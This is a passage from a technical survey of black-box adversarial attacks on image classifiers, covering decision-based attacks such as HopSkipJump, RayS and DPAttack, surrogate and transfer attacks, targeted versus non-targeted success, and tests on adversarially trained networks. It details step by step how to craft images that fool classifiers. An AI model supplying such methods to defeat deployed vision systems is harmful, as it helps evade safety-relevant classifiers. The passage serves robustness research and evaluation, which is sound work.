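where each $u_b$ is a random direction of length 1 and $\delta$ is a small number. Take an image with only two colour values, and suppose the model mislabels it after steps along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), but answers "cat" after steps along (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). Reversing the two failures and averaging all four gives (0.7, 0). The attacker should raise the first value and leave the second alone, even though no single answer revealed this.

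With 3,072 values the estimate is much noisier. If the boundary is flat nearby, 100 queries give a direction about 82 degrees from the true one (a cosine of about 0.14), and 1,000 queries reduce the angle to about 66 degrees. A random guess would typically be close to 90 degrees off, so even a poor estimate helps, but the attack needs many rounds.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the expected estimate points in the right direction as $\delta$ approaches zero. Their error bound grows with $\delta^2 d^2$, where $d$ is the number of colour values, so $\delta$ has to shrink in proportion to $1/d$. This result is about the average over all possible random draws, so an estimate from only 100 draws is still noisy. In a separate theorem, they prove that the image converges to a point where the line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle. The closest boundary point has this property,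 but other points can too. The theorem assumes two classes, a smooth boundary and access to the true gradient.

This version minimises l2 distance. For l-infinity, HopSkipJump uses only the sign of the gradient estimate, so it changes every colour value by the same amount. It then clips the values towards the original image instead of blending the two images.

### Starting from the target class

In a targeted attack, $\phi$ is +1 only when the model returns the target class, so random noise is rarely a suitable start. To have a cat labelled "truck", the attacker starts with an image that the model already labels "truck", usually a photograph of a truck.

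The rest of HopSkipJump stays the same in a targeted attack, but fewer images count as successes. Suppose the model labels a half-and-half blend of the truck and the cat "dog". A non-targeted attacker can keep moving towards the cat, because any label other than "cat" will do, but a targeted one needs the label "truck" and has to go back towards the truck.

### RayS

An attacker can also use labels to measure, by binary search, how far an image must move in any direction $v$ before its label changes, and then look for the direction with the shortest distance. Cheng et al. did this by estimating slopes of the distance, which takes many queries because every slope needs more than one binary search. Their later attack, Sign-OPT, checks only whether a small change of direction makes the distance longer or shorter. That takes one query per change, though the attack typically tries 200 random changes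 before each step.

Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, avoid slopes altogether. They consider only directions in which every colour value moves by the same amount, up or down:

$$g(d) = \min\{r > 0 : f(x + r d) \ne y\}, \qquad d \in \{-1, 1\}^{3072}$$

These are the same extreme perturbations that Square Attack uses. Chen and Gu chose them because FGSM produces perturbations of this form, and earlier work had found that PGD mostly ends with them too. The attack has four steps:

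1. Start with the direction that raises every value.
2. Flip the signs in one block of values and query the image at the shortest distance found so far.
3. If the model labels it correctly, reject the new direction. If not, use binary search to find the new, shorter distance, and keep the direction.
4. Go on to the next block. After trying every block, cut the list of values into twice as many blocks and start again.

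Suppose that raising every value in a cat image by 96 steps out of 255 changes the model's label to "frog". The attacker next tries lowering the first half of the list by 96 and raising the rest by 96. If the model returns "cat", the attacker rejects this direction after one query instead of a full binary search. If it returns "frog", a binary search might show that a change of 70 is enough, and the attacker then accepts a later direction only if it works with a change smaller than 70. At the usual budget, the attack succeeds once the required change falls to 8.

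The single-query check can reject a direction that has a closer crossing, but only if the line in that direction crosses the boundary more than once. Starting with large blocks can save queries, because checking all 3,072 values separately takes at least 3,072 queries. Chen and Gu prove that the one-value-at-a-time version eventually reaches a direction that no single flip can improve, although flipping two values together might improve it.

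Liu and colleagues offer a theory of why such searches work, based on how well a direction matches the true gradient. They calculate how many random sign directions an attacker must draw for an even chance that at least one has a cosine of 0.1 or more with the gradient of a CIFAR-10 image. The paper prints the answer as $1.5^{13}$ (about 195), but its formula gives $1.5 \times 10^{13}$, which is a loose upper bound. If the gradient is spread over many colour values, a normal approximation gives about 47 million draws, still far too many. RayS also doesn't draw directions independently, since each one modifies the best so far. A further theorem covers the block version, but its bound is useful only if the errors in choosing blocks stay small.

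### Two success rates that need care

Mahmood and Rathbun list CIFAR-10 results for RayS and HopSkipJump at an l-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images with 792.8 queries on average, and HopSkipJump on 99.7% with 1,021.6. They credit both results to Chen and Gu, who developed RayS and were therefore testing HopSkipJump as a competitor to their own attack. Mahmood and Rathbun don't say which network was attacked.

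Newer measurements support the RayS figure but not the one for HopSkipJump. When Liu and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a larger perturbation budget of 0.05, RayS succeeded on 99.5% of images within 4,000 queries and HopSkipJump on 53.5%. The 4,000-query limit can't explain why HopSkipJump did worse than its earlier figure implies. If it averaged 1,021.6 queries, at most about a quarter of the images can have needed more than 4,000, so it should have succeeded on at least 74% within the limit, even with the smaller perturbation budget.

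The networks may differ, and the settings may too, because Liu and colleagues tuned HopSkipJump for low query caps. However, the two sources agree on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50 at 0.05, Mahmood and Rathbun list 19.9% for HopSkipJump, and Liu and colleagues measured between 20% and 23% at most caps of 500 queries or more. The 99.7% is therefore doubtful as a general figure for HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 under an l-infinity limit.

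### Using a surrogate when queries are few

HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to estimate directions. An attacker can instead take a direction from the gradient of a surrogate model and query the attacked model only to check it. Park, Miller and McLaughlin built an attack called SQBA on this idea in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024).

SQBA starts with an adversarial image made from the surrogate's gradient and uses binary search to bring it to the attacked model's decision boundary. In each round, it computes surrogate gradients at several points on the line between the original and current images. Gradients computed near the original image are of little use because they point along this line, which the attack has already searched. Those computed about a fifth of the way along or farther are nearly perpendicular to the line and can lead to a closer part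 of the boundary. SQBA picks the gradient that brings the image closest to the original while the model still mislabels it. When these steps become too small, it switches to HopSkipJump's random estimate, using about $10\sqrt{k+1}$ queries in round $k$.

Park and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 first labelled correctly. The table gives success rates in percent.

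| Attack | Surrogate | 100 queries | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | None | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | GoogLeNet | 3.0 | 5.5 | 13.7 | 30.3 |
| HopSkipJump | None | 1.2 | 9.7 | 33.2 | 60.5 |
| SQBA | GoogLeNet | 28.1 | 40.4 | 60.5 | 79.2 |
| SQBA | MobileNet-V2 | 38.4 | 52.1 | 66.1 | 82.0 |

Biased Boundary Attack is the same random walk as Boundary Attack, but with low-frequency noise and steps biased towards a surrogate's gradient. It and SQBA, which also uses a surrogate, did much better than their unguided versions at 1,000 queries. SQBA's lead over HopSkipJump shrank from 37 points at 100 queries to about 21 at 1,000, as the extra queries allowed HopSkipJump to find directions without a surrogate. Against a MobileNet-V2, SQBA's success rate was 72% at 100 queries, compared with 26.8% for the best competitor, Sign-OPT.

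The results at 100 queries probably exaggerate how much the surrogate helps, because HopSkipJump by default uses 100 queries for a single direction estimate and has hardly started by then. Liu and colleagues used fewer queries per estimate when the total number allowed was small, and got 37.0% success at 100 queries on another CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, though under an l-infinity limit.

The comparison also lacks a plain transfer attack. Park and colleagues limited the l2 distance to 10% of the image's l2 length, which is 2.8 for a mid-grey image with values from 0 to 1. That is more than five times the common limit of 0.5 and large enough to allow changing every value by 8/255. At 8/255, Jiang and Chen's transfer attack succeeded on 83.9% of CIFAR-10 images with one submission each. Jiang and Chen used different networks, so a transfer attack might have done worse here, but without that test it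 isn't clear how much SQBA's queries improve on using its surrogate alone.

### Label-only attacks of 2025 and 2026

The newest attacks without a surrogate mostly try to save queries in the steps where RayS is inefficient. ADBA (2025) removes most of the binary searches. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tries both new directions at the same distance. If only one fools the model, it keeps that one. If both do, it reduces the distance until one fails. This identifies the better direction without measuring the exact distance to the boundary along either. TtBA, also from 2025, builds on HopSkipJump instead. It combines the current direction with an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and uses the boundary's curvature to detect when the search is stuck.

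DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, keeps *ADBA*'s comparisons but changes the starting direction and the blocks. It cuts the image into small squares and splits each into frequencies, as JPEG compression does. It then measures how much each frequency varies between squares and adds random noise in the same proportions. The signs of the resulting changes form the starting direction. Building this direction takes no queries, but the full version of the attack uses about 15 to choose the size of the squares. It then compares the result with a second starting direction based on coloured squares, which takes about 13 more queries.

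This starting direction is based on the idea that models should be most sensitive to noise at the frequencies where images vary most. The evidence from ImageNet is mixed. For a vision transformer, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was at least 0.81 for brightness and both colour channels. For a ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for the colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness, even though noise in brightness affected the models far more than noise in colour. The starting direction still worked well on the ResNet-50, fooling it with an average change of 0.078 per value, compared with 0.315 to 0.518 for five standard starts.

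DPAttack bases its blocks on the signs of the starting direction. It treats each run of equal signs as a unit and flips whole runs or groups of runs. If the starting signs are + + + − − + + +, RayS would instead cut the list in the middle and separate the two minuses.

Liu and colleagues give three guarantees for the method:

- The starting direction agrees with the true gradient's signs on more than half of the values, on average. This assumes that a model of the gradient based on image frequencies is accurate enough.
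- After any number of queries, the expected agreement is at least as high as with RayS's fixed blocks.
- To isolate a block of $n$ values that share a gradient sign, fixed halving needs on the order of $\log_2(3072/n)$ steps on CIFAR-10, up to about 11.6. DPAttack needs on the order of the number of runs that overlap the block.

The last two guarantees assume that the gradient's signs form blocks and that runs wholly inside a block are right more than half the time. But the paper reports that in convolutional networks the steepest slopes change sign at almost every value, so few of DPAttack's longer runs can lie inside such a block. The proof of the second guarantee also has a gap. It assumes that the gains from flipping neighbouring runs always cancel because the runs start with opposite signs. But if both runs start with the wrong sign, flipping them together corrects both, and the gains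 add up.

The experiments are better evidence. In a test on a vision transformer with 500 queries, the attack succeeded on 75.5% of ImageNet images with the old start and *ADBA*'s blocks. Using only the new blocks left the rate at 75.5%, and using only the new start raised it to 77.0%. Using both raised it to 85.5%, so most of the improvement comes from combining them.

On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with an l-infinity budget of 0.05, or 12.75/255, using 200 images. The table shows the success rate in percent at several limits on the number of queries. The DPAttack figures are for the version that chooses the size of its squares during the attack.

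| Attack | 50 queries | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 27.0 | 37.0 | 41.0 | 46.5 | 49.5 | 53.5 |
| TtBA | 0.0 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 57.0 | 77.5 | 96.0 |
| RayS | 5.0 | 13.5 | 33.0 | 75.0 | 93.5 | 99.5 |
| *ADBA* | 10.0 | 32.5 | 64.5 | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100 |
| DPAttack | 31.0 | 51.0 | 72.5 | 92.0 | 97.0 | 100 |

DPAttack does better than *ADBA* when the query cap is low. At 100 queries it leads by 18.5 points, and on a VGG-16 it leads by 19 points, which is too large to be chance with 200 images. From 500 queries up, the two are level. At the highest cap, both succeeded on every ResNet-18 image, so their query counts are directly comparable. DPAttack averaged 192 queries with a median of 97, and *ADBA* averaged 214 with a median of 130.

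Small differences in the table mean little. HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 43.5% at 150 queries to 41.0% at 200, which couldn't happen if both figures came from the same runs. A version of DPAttack with a fixed square size averaged 183 queries, but that size was chosen because it gave the best success rates across the query caps, so 192 is the fairer figure.

Square Attack averaged 147 queries on another CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that returned probabilities. DPAttack's figure of 192 is close, but its budget was about 60% larger.

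## Targeted and non-targeted success compared

Most of the success rates so far are for non-targeted attacks. Several groups have also run the same attack on the same CIFAR-10 model both with and without a target label. The two success rates are nearly equal when the attacker can keep querying the model, though targeted attacks need more queries and larger changes to the image. If the attacker instead makes the images on a surrogate model, the targeted rate is far lower than the non-targeted rate.

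### One wrong class or any of nine

Every targeted success is also a non-targeted one, so an attacker who only wants an error can run a targeted attack on each of the nine wrong classes and stop at the first success. If attacks always found an adversarial image when one existed within the perturbation budget, this procedure and a non-targeted attack would succeed on the same photographs. Real attacks miss some of these images, and nine runs can take nine times as many queries as one. A transfer attacker who gets only one submission per photograph can't try all nine classes.

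Let $\tau$ be the targeted success rate averaged over all nine wrong classes, and $\sigma$ the share of images on which at least one of the nine attempts succeeds. Then

$$\tau \le \sigma \le \min(1,\, 9\tau)$$

The targeted rate equals the best-of-nine rate if each image can be pushed into either all nine target classes or none. If every vulnerable image can be pushed into only one class, the best-of-nine rate is nine times the targeted rate. A targeted rate of 10% is therefore compatible with a best-of-nine rate anywhere from 10% to 90%.

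*Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024) tests its attack on 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, targeting each of the nine incorrect classes in turn. This gives 900 trials per network, each limited to 1,000 queries. The attack had high success rates on three networks, and successful trials averaged a few dozen queries. Because every class is targeted, the results don't depend on a random choice of targets. But they are less precise than results from 900 separate images would be, since the trials reuse the same 100.

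### The one-in-nine baseline

Some images from a non-targeted attack will be assigned a given target class by chance. If the attack succeeds on a share $s$ of images and the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each wrong class receives $s/9$ of the images. With a 90% non-targeted success rate, 10% of images would be assigned any given wrong class.

Classifiers mistake an image for some wrong classes more often than others. Cats and dogs have similar shapes, fur and poses, so a classifier will often rank "dog" second for a photograph of a cat. Many non-targeted attacks also push the image towards the second-ranked class, because they reduce the gap between its score and the true class's score.

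The one-in-nine baseline holds even when an attack's errors are uneven, as long as the tester draws each image's target at random from the nine wrong labels. Suppose an attack gets 100 cat photographs mislabelled, 60 of them as "dog" and 2 as "truck". An attacker who had named "dog" in advance would score 60%, and one who had named "truck" would score 2%. With random targets, the expected score is one in nine, because whichever wrong label an image gets, the chance that the tester drew that label is 1/9.

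### Query attacks run both ways

A score-based attack needs only a small change to aim at a class $t$. The attacker replaces the margin with

$$m_t(x) = \max_{j \ne t} \log p_j(x) - \log p_t(x)$$

and lowers it until it is negative. For a correctly classified image, this starts at least as high as the non-targeted margin, and the two are equal only if $t$ is the runner-up. A non-targeted attacker can also switch to another class partway through if that class becomes easier to reach.

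*A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) lists targeted and non-targeted results for ZOO, which estimates slopes from class probabilities. The table also gives results from Bhagoji and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues' results for SimBA and EigenBA. All distances are on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Non-targeted success | Targeted success | Mean l2 distance, non-targeted | Mean l2 distance, targeted |
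|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 100% | 96.8% | 0.200 | 0.399 |
| Ten steps, every slope measured | 100% | 100% | 0.258 | 0.351 |
| Ten steps, groups of eight | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.316 | 0.495 |
| SimBA | 99.8% | 94.4% | 0.578 | 0.782 |
| EigenBA | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.472 | 0.692 |

Targeted and non-targeted success rates differ by at most 5.4 percentage points, but every targeted attack changed the images 35% to 100% more than its non-targeted counterpart. ZOO had no distance limit, so its targeted attack could reach 96.8% success with twice the average distance. Under a fixed l2 limit, such as 0.3, its two success rates would probably be much further apart.

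The two ten-step attacks are by Bhagoji and colleagues, who drew each target at random from the nine wrong classes. They gave the targeted and non-targeted attacks the same number of queries and the same perturbation limit of 8/255. The targeted attacks changed the images more, but stayed within that limit. On a second, wider network, the targeted version with groups of eight succeeded on 94.0% of images.

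Zhou and colleagues stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, so their experiment also shows how many queries the attacks needed. On CIFAR-10, with a cap of 2,000 queries and failed attacks counted as 2,000, SimBA's mean rose from 471 queries for non-targeted attacks to 883 for targeted ones, and EigenBA's rose from 99 to 244. On ImageNet, with a cap of 10,000, EigenBA's mean rose eightfold, from 518 to 4,140, and its success rate fell from 98.6% to 80.6%. The target class on ImageNet is one of 999 wrong classes and may start much lower in the model's ranking, which could explain the steeper rise. CIFAR-10 results therefore probably understate how many queries a targeted attack would need against a model with many classes.

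Mahmood and Rathbun list another pair of CIFAR-10 results, for a score-based attack called qMeta. The non-targeted version succeeded on 92% of images with an average of 1,765 queries, and the targeted version on 93% with 3,667. The doubling in queries fits the other results. The slightly higher targeted rate could come from sampling noise or from different settings for the two runs. It can't mean that targeted attacks are easier, since every targeted success also counts as a non-targeted one.

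Two results without a non-targeted counterpart also show that an attacker with enough queries can usually get a chosen label on CIFAR-10:

- *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) reports 99.6% success on 1,000 images with random targets. The attack averaged 4,910 queries, with a cap of one million, against the same network design that ZOO attacked.
- Mahmood and Rathbun list 95% targeted success at 5,000 queries for two label-only attacks, QEBA and NonLinear-BA. They give the limit as an l2 distance of 0.0001, which is less than the effect of changing one colour value by one step. If the figure is a mean squared error, the measure these attacks usually report, the limit is an l2 distance of about 0.55.

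### The same comparison with a surrogate

The comparison changes when the attacker can't adjust each image using the attacked model's answers. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) attacked a ResNet-56 that had 92.78% accuracy. They trained a small substitute network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, labelled by the attacked model. They needed at least 50,000 queries to do this, but didn't use any of them to test an adversarial image.

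Mahmood and Rathbun report success rates of 74.1% for non-targeted attacks and 22.3% for targeted ones. If the targets were random, non-targeted attacks would produce the target label by chance on about 74.1/9, or 8.2%, of the images. Targeted attacks would then have produced it about 2.7 times as often, though they still failed on more than three quarters of the images.

It is unclear whether the 22.3% counts only images that got the chosen label. Mahmood and colleagues define targeted success that way, but their main measure is the share of adversarial images that the model "correctly identifies". If they got the 22.3% by subtracting that share from 100%, it would include images given other wrong labels, and the rate for the chosen label would be lower.

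The 52-point gap is about ten times the largest gap in the table of query attacks. The networks and limits differ, so the ratio isn't exact, but no plausible adjustment would make the gaps equal.

Such a gap can also arise without transfer. Bhagoji and colleagues' single-step attack, which queried the attacked model itself, succeeded 86.0% of the time when any wrong label counted and 23.0% when the target was random, almost the same rates as the surrogate attack. A white-box attack with the true gradient reached only 23.5% on random targets, so poor gradient estimates didn't cause the low targeted rate. Taking ten steps instead of one raised the targeted rate to 100%.

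A single step often moves an image out of its true class but into a class other than the target. An attacker who can query the model again can correct the direction. A transfer attacker can take many steps on the surrogate, but these corrections lead towards images that the surrogate assigns to the target class, and the attacked model may classify them differently. Unlimited queries remove most of the difference between targeted and non-targeted success because the attacker can make corrections using the attacked model.

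### How the tester picks the class

The rule for choosing the target class $t$ affects the attacker's starting margin. Suppose a model gives a cat photograph these probabilities: cat 0.90, dog 0.07, frog 0.015, deer 0.006, bird 0.004, horse 0.002, airplane 0.0012, truck 0.0008, automobile 0.0006 and ship 0.0004. The attacker has to remove a margin of $\log(0.90/p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the target's probability.

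| Rule | Target in this example | Starting margin |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely wrong class | Dog | 2.6 |
| Random wrong class | Any of the nine | 5.8 on average |
| Median wrong class | Horse | 6.1 |
| Least likely class | Ship | 7.7 |

A targeted attacker starts with the same margin as a non-targeted attacker under the first rule, and with a margin three times as large under the last. The starting margin is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a small change to the image may reduce one margin faster than another.

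Drawing targets at random gives an average over easy and hard classes, but two testers who draw different targets for the same images can get different results. The median rule, which Zheng and colleagues use in *BlackboxBench*, avoids this by targeting the fifth most likely of the nine wrong classes. It also leaves out the most and least likely wrong classes, so no image gets an easy target such as "dog" in the example.

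Zheng and colleagues also allow targeted attacks 100,000 queries on CIFAR-10, compared with 10,000 for non-targeted ones. This makes the success rates for the two goals hard to compare, because an attack that needs 30,000 queries on an image counts as a success if it is targeted but as a failure if it isn't. The higher cap does make sense for comparing targeted attacks with each other, since a low cap might leave most of them with few successes.

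Zhou and colleagues used 2,000 queries for both targeted and non-targeted attacks, which is the fairer test of how much harder it is to force a chosen label. In the studies above, the query limits for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 range from 1,000 to one million, so a targeted success rate close to 100% is hard to interpret without knowing the limit.

### Whether the chosen label transfers

A targeted image can fail on another model in two ways: the model may still give the true label, or it may give a wrong label that the attacker didn't want. As long as $t$ is a wrong class, the targeted rate is a product:

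$$P\big(f(x^*) = t\big) = P\big(f(x^*) \ne y\big) \times P\big(f(x^*) = t \,\big|\, f(x^*) \ne y\big)$$

The first factor is how often the model errs, and the second is how often the wrong label is the one the attacker chose. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) showed on ImageNet how different the two can be. Liu and Chen's group is not the one that later developed DPAttack. They used 100 images that five networks all classified correctly, and hand-picked a target label for each that was far in meaning from the true one.

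With one network as the surrogate, non-targeted images fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time. Every targeted image got its chosen label from the surrogate, but only 0% to 4% did from another network. Larger perturbations didn't help. The typical change was already large, at about 23 steps per colour value, so a tight limit on perturbation size doesn't explain the failure.

Liu and colleagues then made each image using four networks and tested it on the fifth. The three ResNets now assigned the chosen label to 38%, 43% and 46% of the images, VGG-16 to 24% and GoogLeNet to 11%. The ResNets probably had the highest rates because the four networks used against each one included the other two ResNets. Non-targeted images made the same way fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time and needed smaller changes than the targeted images.

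They also submitted images to Clarifai, whose training data and architecture they didn't know. Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's, so they judged by eye whether a returned label was unrelated to the original image and whether it was close to the target label.

| Targeted images made on | Label unrelated to the original | Label close to the target | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
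| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% | 4% |
| Four networks | 76% | 18% | 24% |

Using four surrogates raised the share of errors by a third, but made an error about seven times as likely to be close to the one the attacker chose. Several surrogates therefore help a targeted attacker much more than they help one who only wants a mistake. The exact ratio is uncertain because the 2% represents two images.

Single-step attacks did even worse on ImageNet. Most of their targeted images didn't get the chosen label even on the network used to make them, however large the change. Such an attack can only produce images along one line from the original. Liu and colleagues mapped the labels on a plane that passed through one photograph and contained the gradient direction. No network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 classes there, so most targets weren't on the plane. A line is more likely to reach the target when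 there are only ten classes, which may be why the single-step attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded on 23% of images.

A targeted attacker can also use a loss that rewards distance from the true class as well as closeness to the target, so that the image doesn't stay near its original label. Mahmood and Rathbun describe one such method and list success rates of 39.5% and 39.3% for it on two ImageNet networks.

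Mahmood and Rathbun also list CIFAR-10 results for DaST, which trains a surrogate without real images. A generator produces training images for each of the ten classes, and the surrogate learns to copy the attacked model's outputs when queried with them. Against a VGG-16, the non-targeted success rates are 28.42% and 59.71%, and the targeted ones are 19.78% and 20.22%. Mahmood and Rathbun don't show which targeted rate goes with which non-targeted rate, but even the higher non-targeted rate gives a baseline of only 6.6% (one ninth of 59.71%), so the chosen label transferred more often than chance would predict.

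In the DaST and ResNet-56 experiments, both from 2020, targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 transferred for about one image in five. Newer methods probably do better. Among the transfer attacks that Zheng and colleagues compared, the Bayesian surrogate did best for targeted attacks, and SIA, which transforms blocks of the image, did best for non-targeted ones. In the earlier CIFAR-10 tests, the Bayesian surrogate raised non-targeted success from 43% to 83%. If even part of that gain carries over to targeted attacks, an attacker with CIFAR-10's training images can now succeed on more than one image in five.

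## Tests on defended models

The comparisons so far mostly used undefended models. Adversarial training makes black-box attacks much less successful, but the size of the effect depends on which model the attacker uses to make the adversarial images. Unless marked otherwise, the attacks below are non-targeted with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the percentages are accuracy under attack.

### Transfer to an adversarially trained network

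Mądry and colleagues tested transfer on their wide PGD-trained network, which had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a direct 20-step attack. Its accuracy was 86.0% on PGD images made using a normally trained network of the same design, and 64.2% on those made using a second PGD-trained network that started from different random weights.

If the images that the network originally misclassified stay misclassified under attack, those accuracies correspond to success rates of 1.5% with the ordinary surrogate, 26.5% with the defended one and 47.5% for the direct attack. The defended surrogate was therefore about 18 times as effective as the ordinary one. Testing with only the ordinary surrogate would have made the network look almost immune to transfer attacks.

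The table gives results for three wide networks: one trained normally, one on FGSM images and one on PGD images. All the attacks use seven steps of PGD, so the direct attack on the PGD-trained network leaves it with 50.0% accuracy instead of 45.8%.

| Images made on | Ordinary network | FGSM-trained network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (unaltered) | 95.2 | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| A separate ordinary network | 0.0 | 56.5 | 86.0 |
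| A separate FGSM-trained network | 51.3 | 0.0 | 86.3 |
| A separate PGD-trained network | 79.7 | 71.6 | 64.2 |
| The attacked network itself | 4.1 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

Adversarial images also transfer poorly from defended networks to ordinary ones. Those made on the PGD-trained network succeeded on about 16% of the images that the ordinary network originally classified correctly, while those made on another ordinary network succeeded on all of them. Jiang and Chen's newer CIFAR-10 results for adversarially trained surrogates fit this pattern.

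Mądry and colleagues conclude that larger networks are harder to attack by transfer. Their narrower PGD-trained network kept only 57.7% accuracy on images from a copy of itself, compared with 64.2% for the wide one. But the narrower network was also less accurate on clean images, at 79.4%. The attack succeeded on nearly the same share of the images each network had first classified correctly, 27.3% for the narrow network and 26.5% for the wide one. Among ordinary networks, the narrow one did better, keeping 6.6% accuracy while the wide one kept none. These figures support the claim about size much less well than the claim that adversarial training reduces transfer.

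More recent attacks show the same gap on ImageNet. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used two ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. They used a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 500 images that every tested model classified correctly before the attack. PGD images made on the ordinary network fooled the defended one 0.4% of the time, compared with 32.2% for a direct attack. The best of six newer transfer methods fooled it only 2.2% of the time.

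Those newer methods also helped little between defended models. Across four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with different architectures, plain PGD transferred 5.8% of the time, and OPS, the strongest of the newer methods on undefended models, transferred 5.9% of the time. On undefended models, OPS had raised the average transfer rate from 2.8% to 14.3%. A ranking of transfer methods on undefended models is therefore little help in choosing one for a defended model.

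### A transfer attack that beat the direct one

In one column of Mądry and colleagues' results, a transfer attack did better than a direct attack, which looks wrong. Images made on a separate ordinary network reduced the ordinary wide network's accuracy to 0.0%, while a direct attack with the same number of steps reduced it to 4.1%. An attacker with full access to a network can always train a copy and attack that instead, so a well-executed direct attack should never do worse than transfer.

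Using too few steps doesn't fully explain the gap, because 20 steps of direct PGD still left 3.5% accuracy. A typing error also seems unlikely, because FGSM shows the same reversal, with transfer leaving 21.3% accuracy and the direct attack leaving 32.7%. On the narrower ordinary network, the direct attack was stronger, as expected. Direct PGD left 1.2% accuracy, while transfer from the network's copy left 6.6%.

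Overconfidence is one possible cause. When a network gives its answer a probability close to 1, the cross-entropy loss is nearly flat, and its gradients can be too small to calculate reliably. Images made on another network don't depend on those gradients. The two results may also come from different training runs, because the transfer experiment used independently initialised networks. Mądry and colleagues don't discuss the cell. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with defended networks, but it shows that even PGD on an undefended model can miss adversarial images that another attack finds.

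### A network with secret weights

For a public challenge, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) released the architecture and training code of a defended CIFAR-10 network but kept its weights and random seed secret. They published a digital fingerprint of the weights file so anyone could later check that they hadn't replaced the network. Contestants sent in altered versions of all 10,000 test images, and the organisers returned the network's label for each one.

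The best transfer attack, which used PGD on a defended network that the organisers had made public, left the network with 63.39% accuracy. FGSM images made on an ordinary public network left it with 85.23%. All four attacks on the final black-box leaderboard were the organisers' own starting entries. The organisers had promised a place to any valid attack that beat the others, so apparently no contestant did, though the page doesn't give the number of submissions.

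When the organisers released the weights in December 2017, a white-box attack with 20 steps of PGD lowered the accuracy to 47.04%. Ten random restarts lowered it to 45.21% the following August, and the best attack that month left 44.71%. Accuracy had therefore been about 16 percentage points higher against the best known transfer attack while the weights were secret, and later improvements to the white-box attack lowered it by only two or three more points.

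The challenge also casts doubt on one of the paper's transfer results. In the paper, images from the defended copy were much less effective when made with Carlini and Wagner's loss instead of cross-entropy, leaving 78.7% accuracy instead of 64.2%. In the challenge, the corresponding accuracies were 64.38% and 63.39%, so the loss alone is unlikely to explain the paper's much larger gap.

### Ordinary surrogates at three times the usual budget

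A larger perturbation budget doesn't necessarily make an attack succeed if the attacker has the wrong surrogate. In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) allowed changes of 0.1 (25.5/255). They trained a ResNet-18 surrogate on the full training set, used it to generate PGD images, and tested those images on four ordinary CIFAR-10 models and four defended ones.

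| Attack at 0.1 | Ordinary models | Defended models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 to 94.4 | 86.5 to 92.0 |
| PGD on the fully trained surrogate | 0.8 to 4.6 | 79.4 to 88.1 |
| First-layer attack, surrogate trained on few images | 20.0 to 25.9 | 67.4 to 72.9 |
| Direct attack (AutoAttack) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

PGD on the fully trained surrogate succeeded on about 97% of the images that the ordinary models had classified correctly, but on only about 6% of those that the defended models had classified correctly. The direct attack, however, found an adversarial version within this budget for every image the defended models classified correctly. Resistance to transfer from an ordinary surrogate is therefore very weak evidence that a model is robust.

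The first-layer attack is the "lightweight" one in the paper's title. It assumes an attacker who has a few labelled test images but can't query the model or obtain its training data. A network trained on so few images is a poor classifier, but its first layer can still learn features similar to those in a well-trained network. The attacker picks a guide image from another class, $x_g$, and alters the original until the two look alike to that layer, $h$:

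$$\min_{x^*} \; \max_{\Delta,\, \Delta_g} \; d\big(h(x_g + \Delta_g),\, h(x^* + \Delta)\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two sets of features, and $x^*$ must stay within the budget. The inner maximum adds small disturbances $\Delta$ and $\Delta_g$ that push the features apart again. An altered image that still resembles the guide despite these disturbances is more likely to work on a network whose first layer differs slightly from the surrogate's.

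This attack was weaker than ordinary transfer on the undefended models but stronger on the defended ones, where it lowered average accuracy to 71.2%, compared with 83.6% for PGD. Sun and colleagues found the same reversal on ImageNet and left the explanation to future work. Some of the effect may come from general damage to the image, since Wang and colleagues warn that even at 16/255, transfer success can reflect distortion that would make any model less accurate. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control.

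### Gradient masking

A defence can make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial images, which is called gradient masking. For example, if a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image, a tiny change to a value almost never changes the rounded result, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Square Attack avoids this problem because, at a budget of 8/255, it can move a value by 16 steps at once, which always changes the rounded value. The returned probabilities then show whether the move helped.

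Comparing white-box and black-box results can reveal gradient masking. A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has, and more. If the black-box attack finds more adversarial images, the white-box attack has missed some, and its result overstates the model's robustness.

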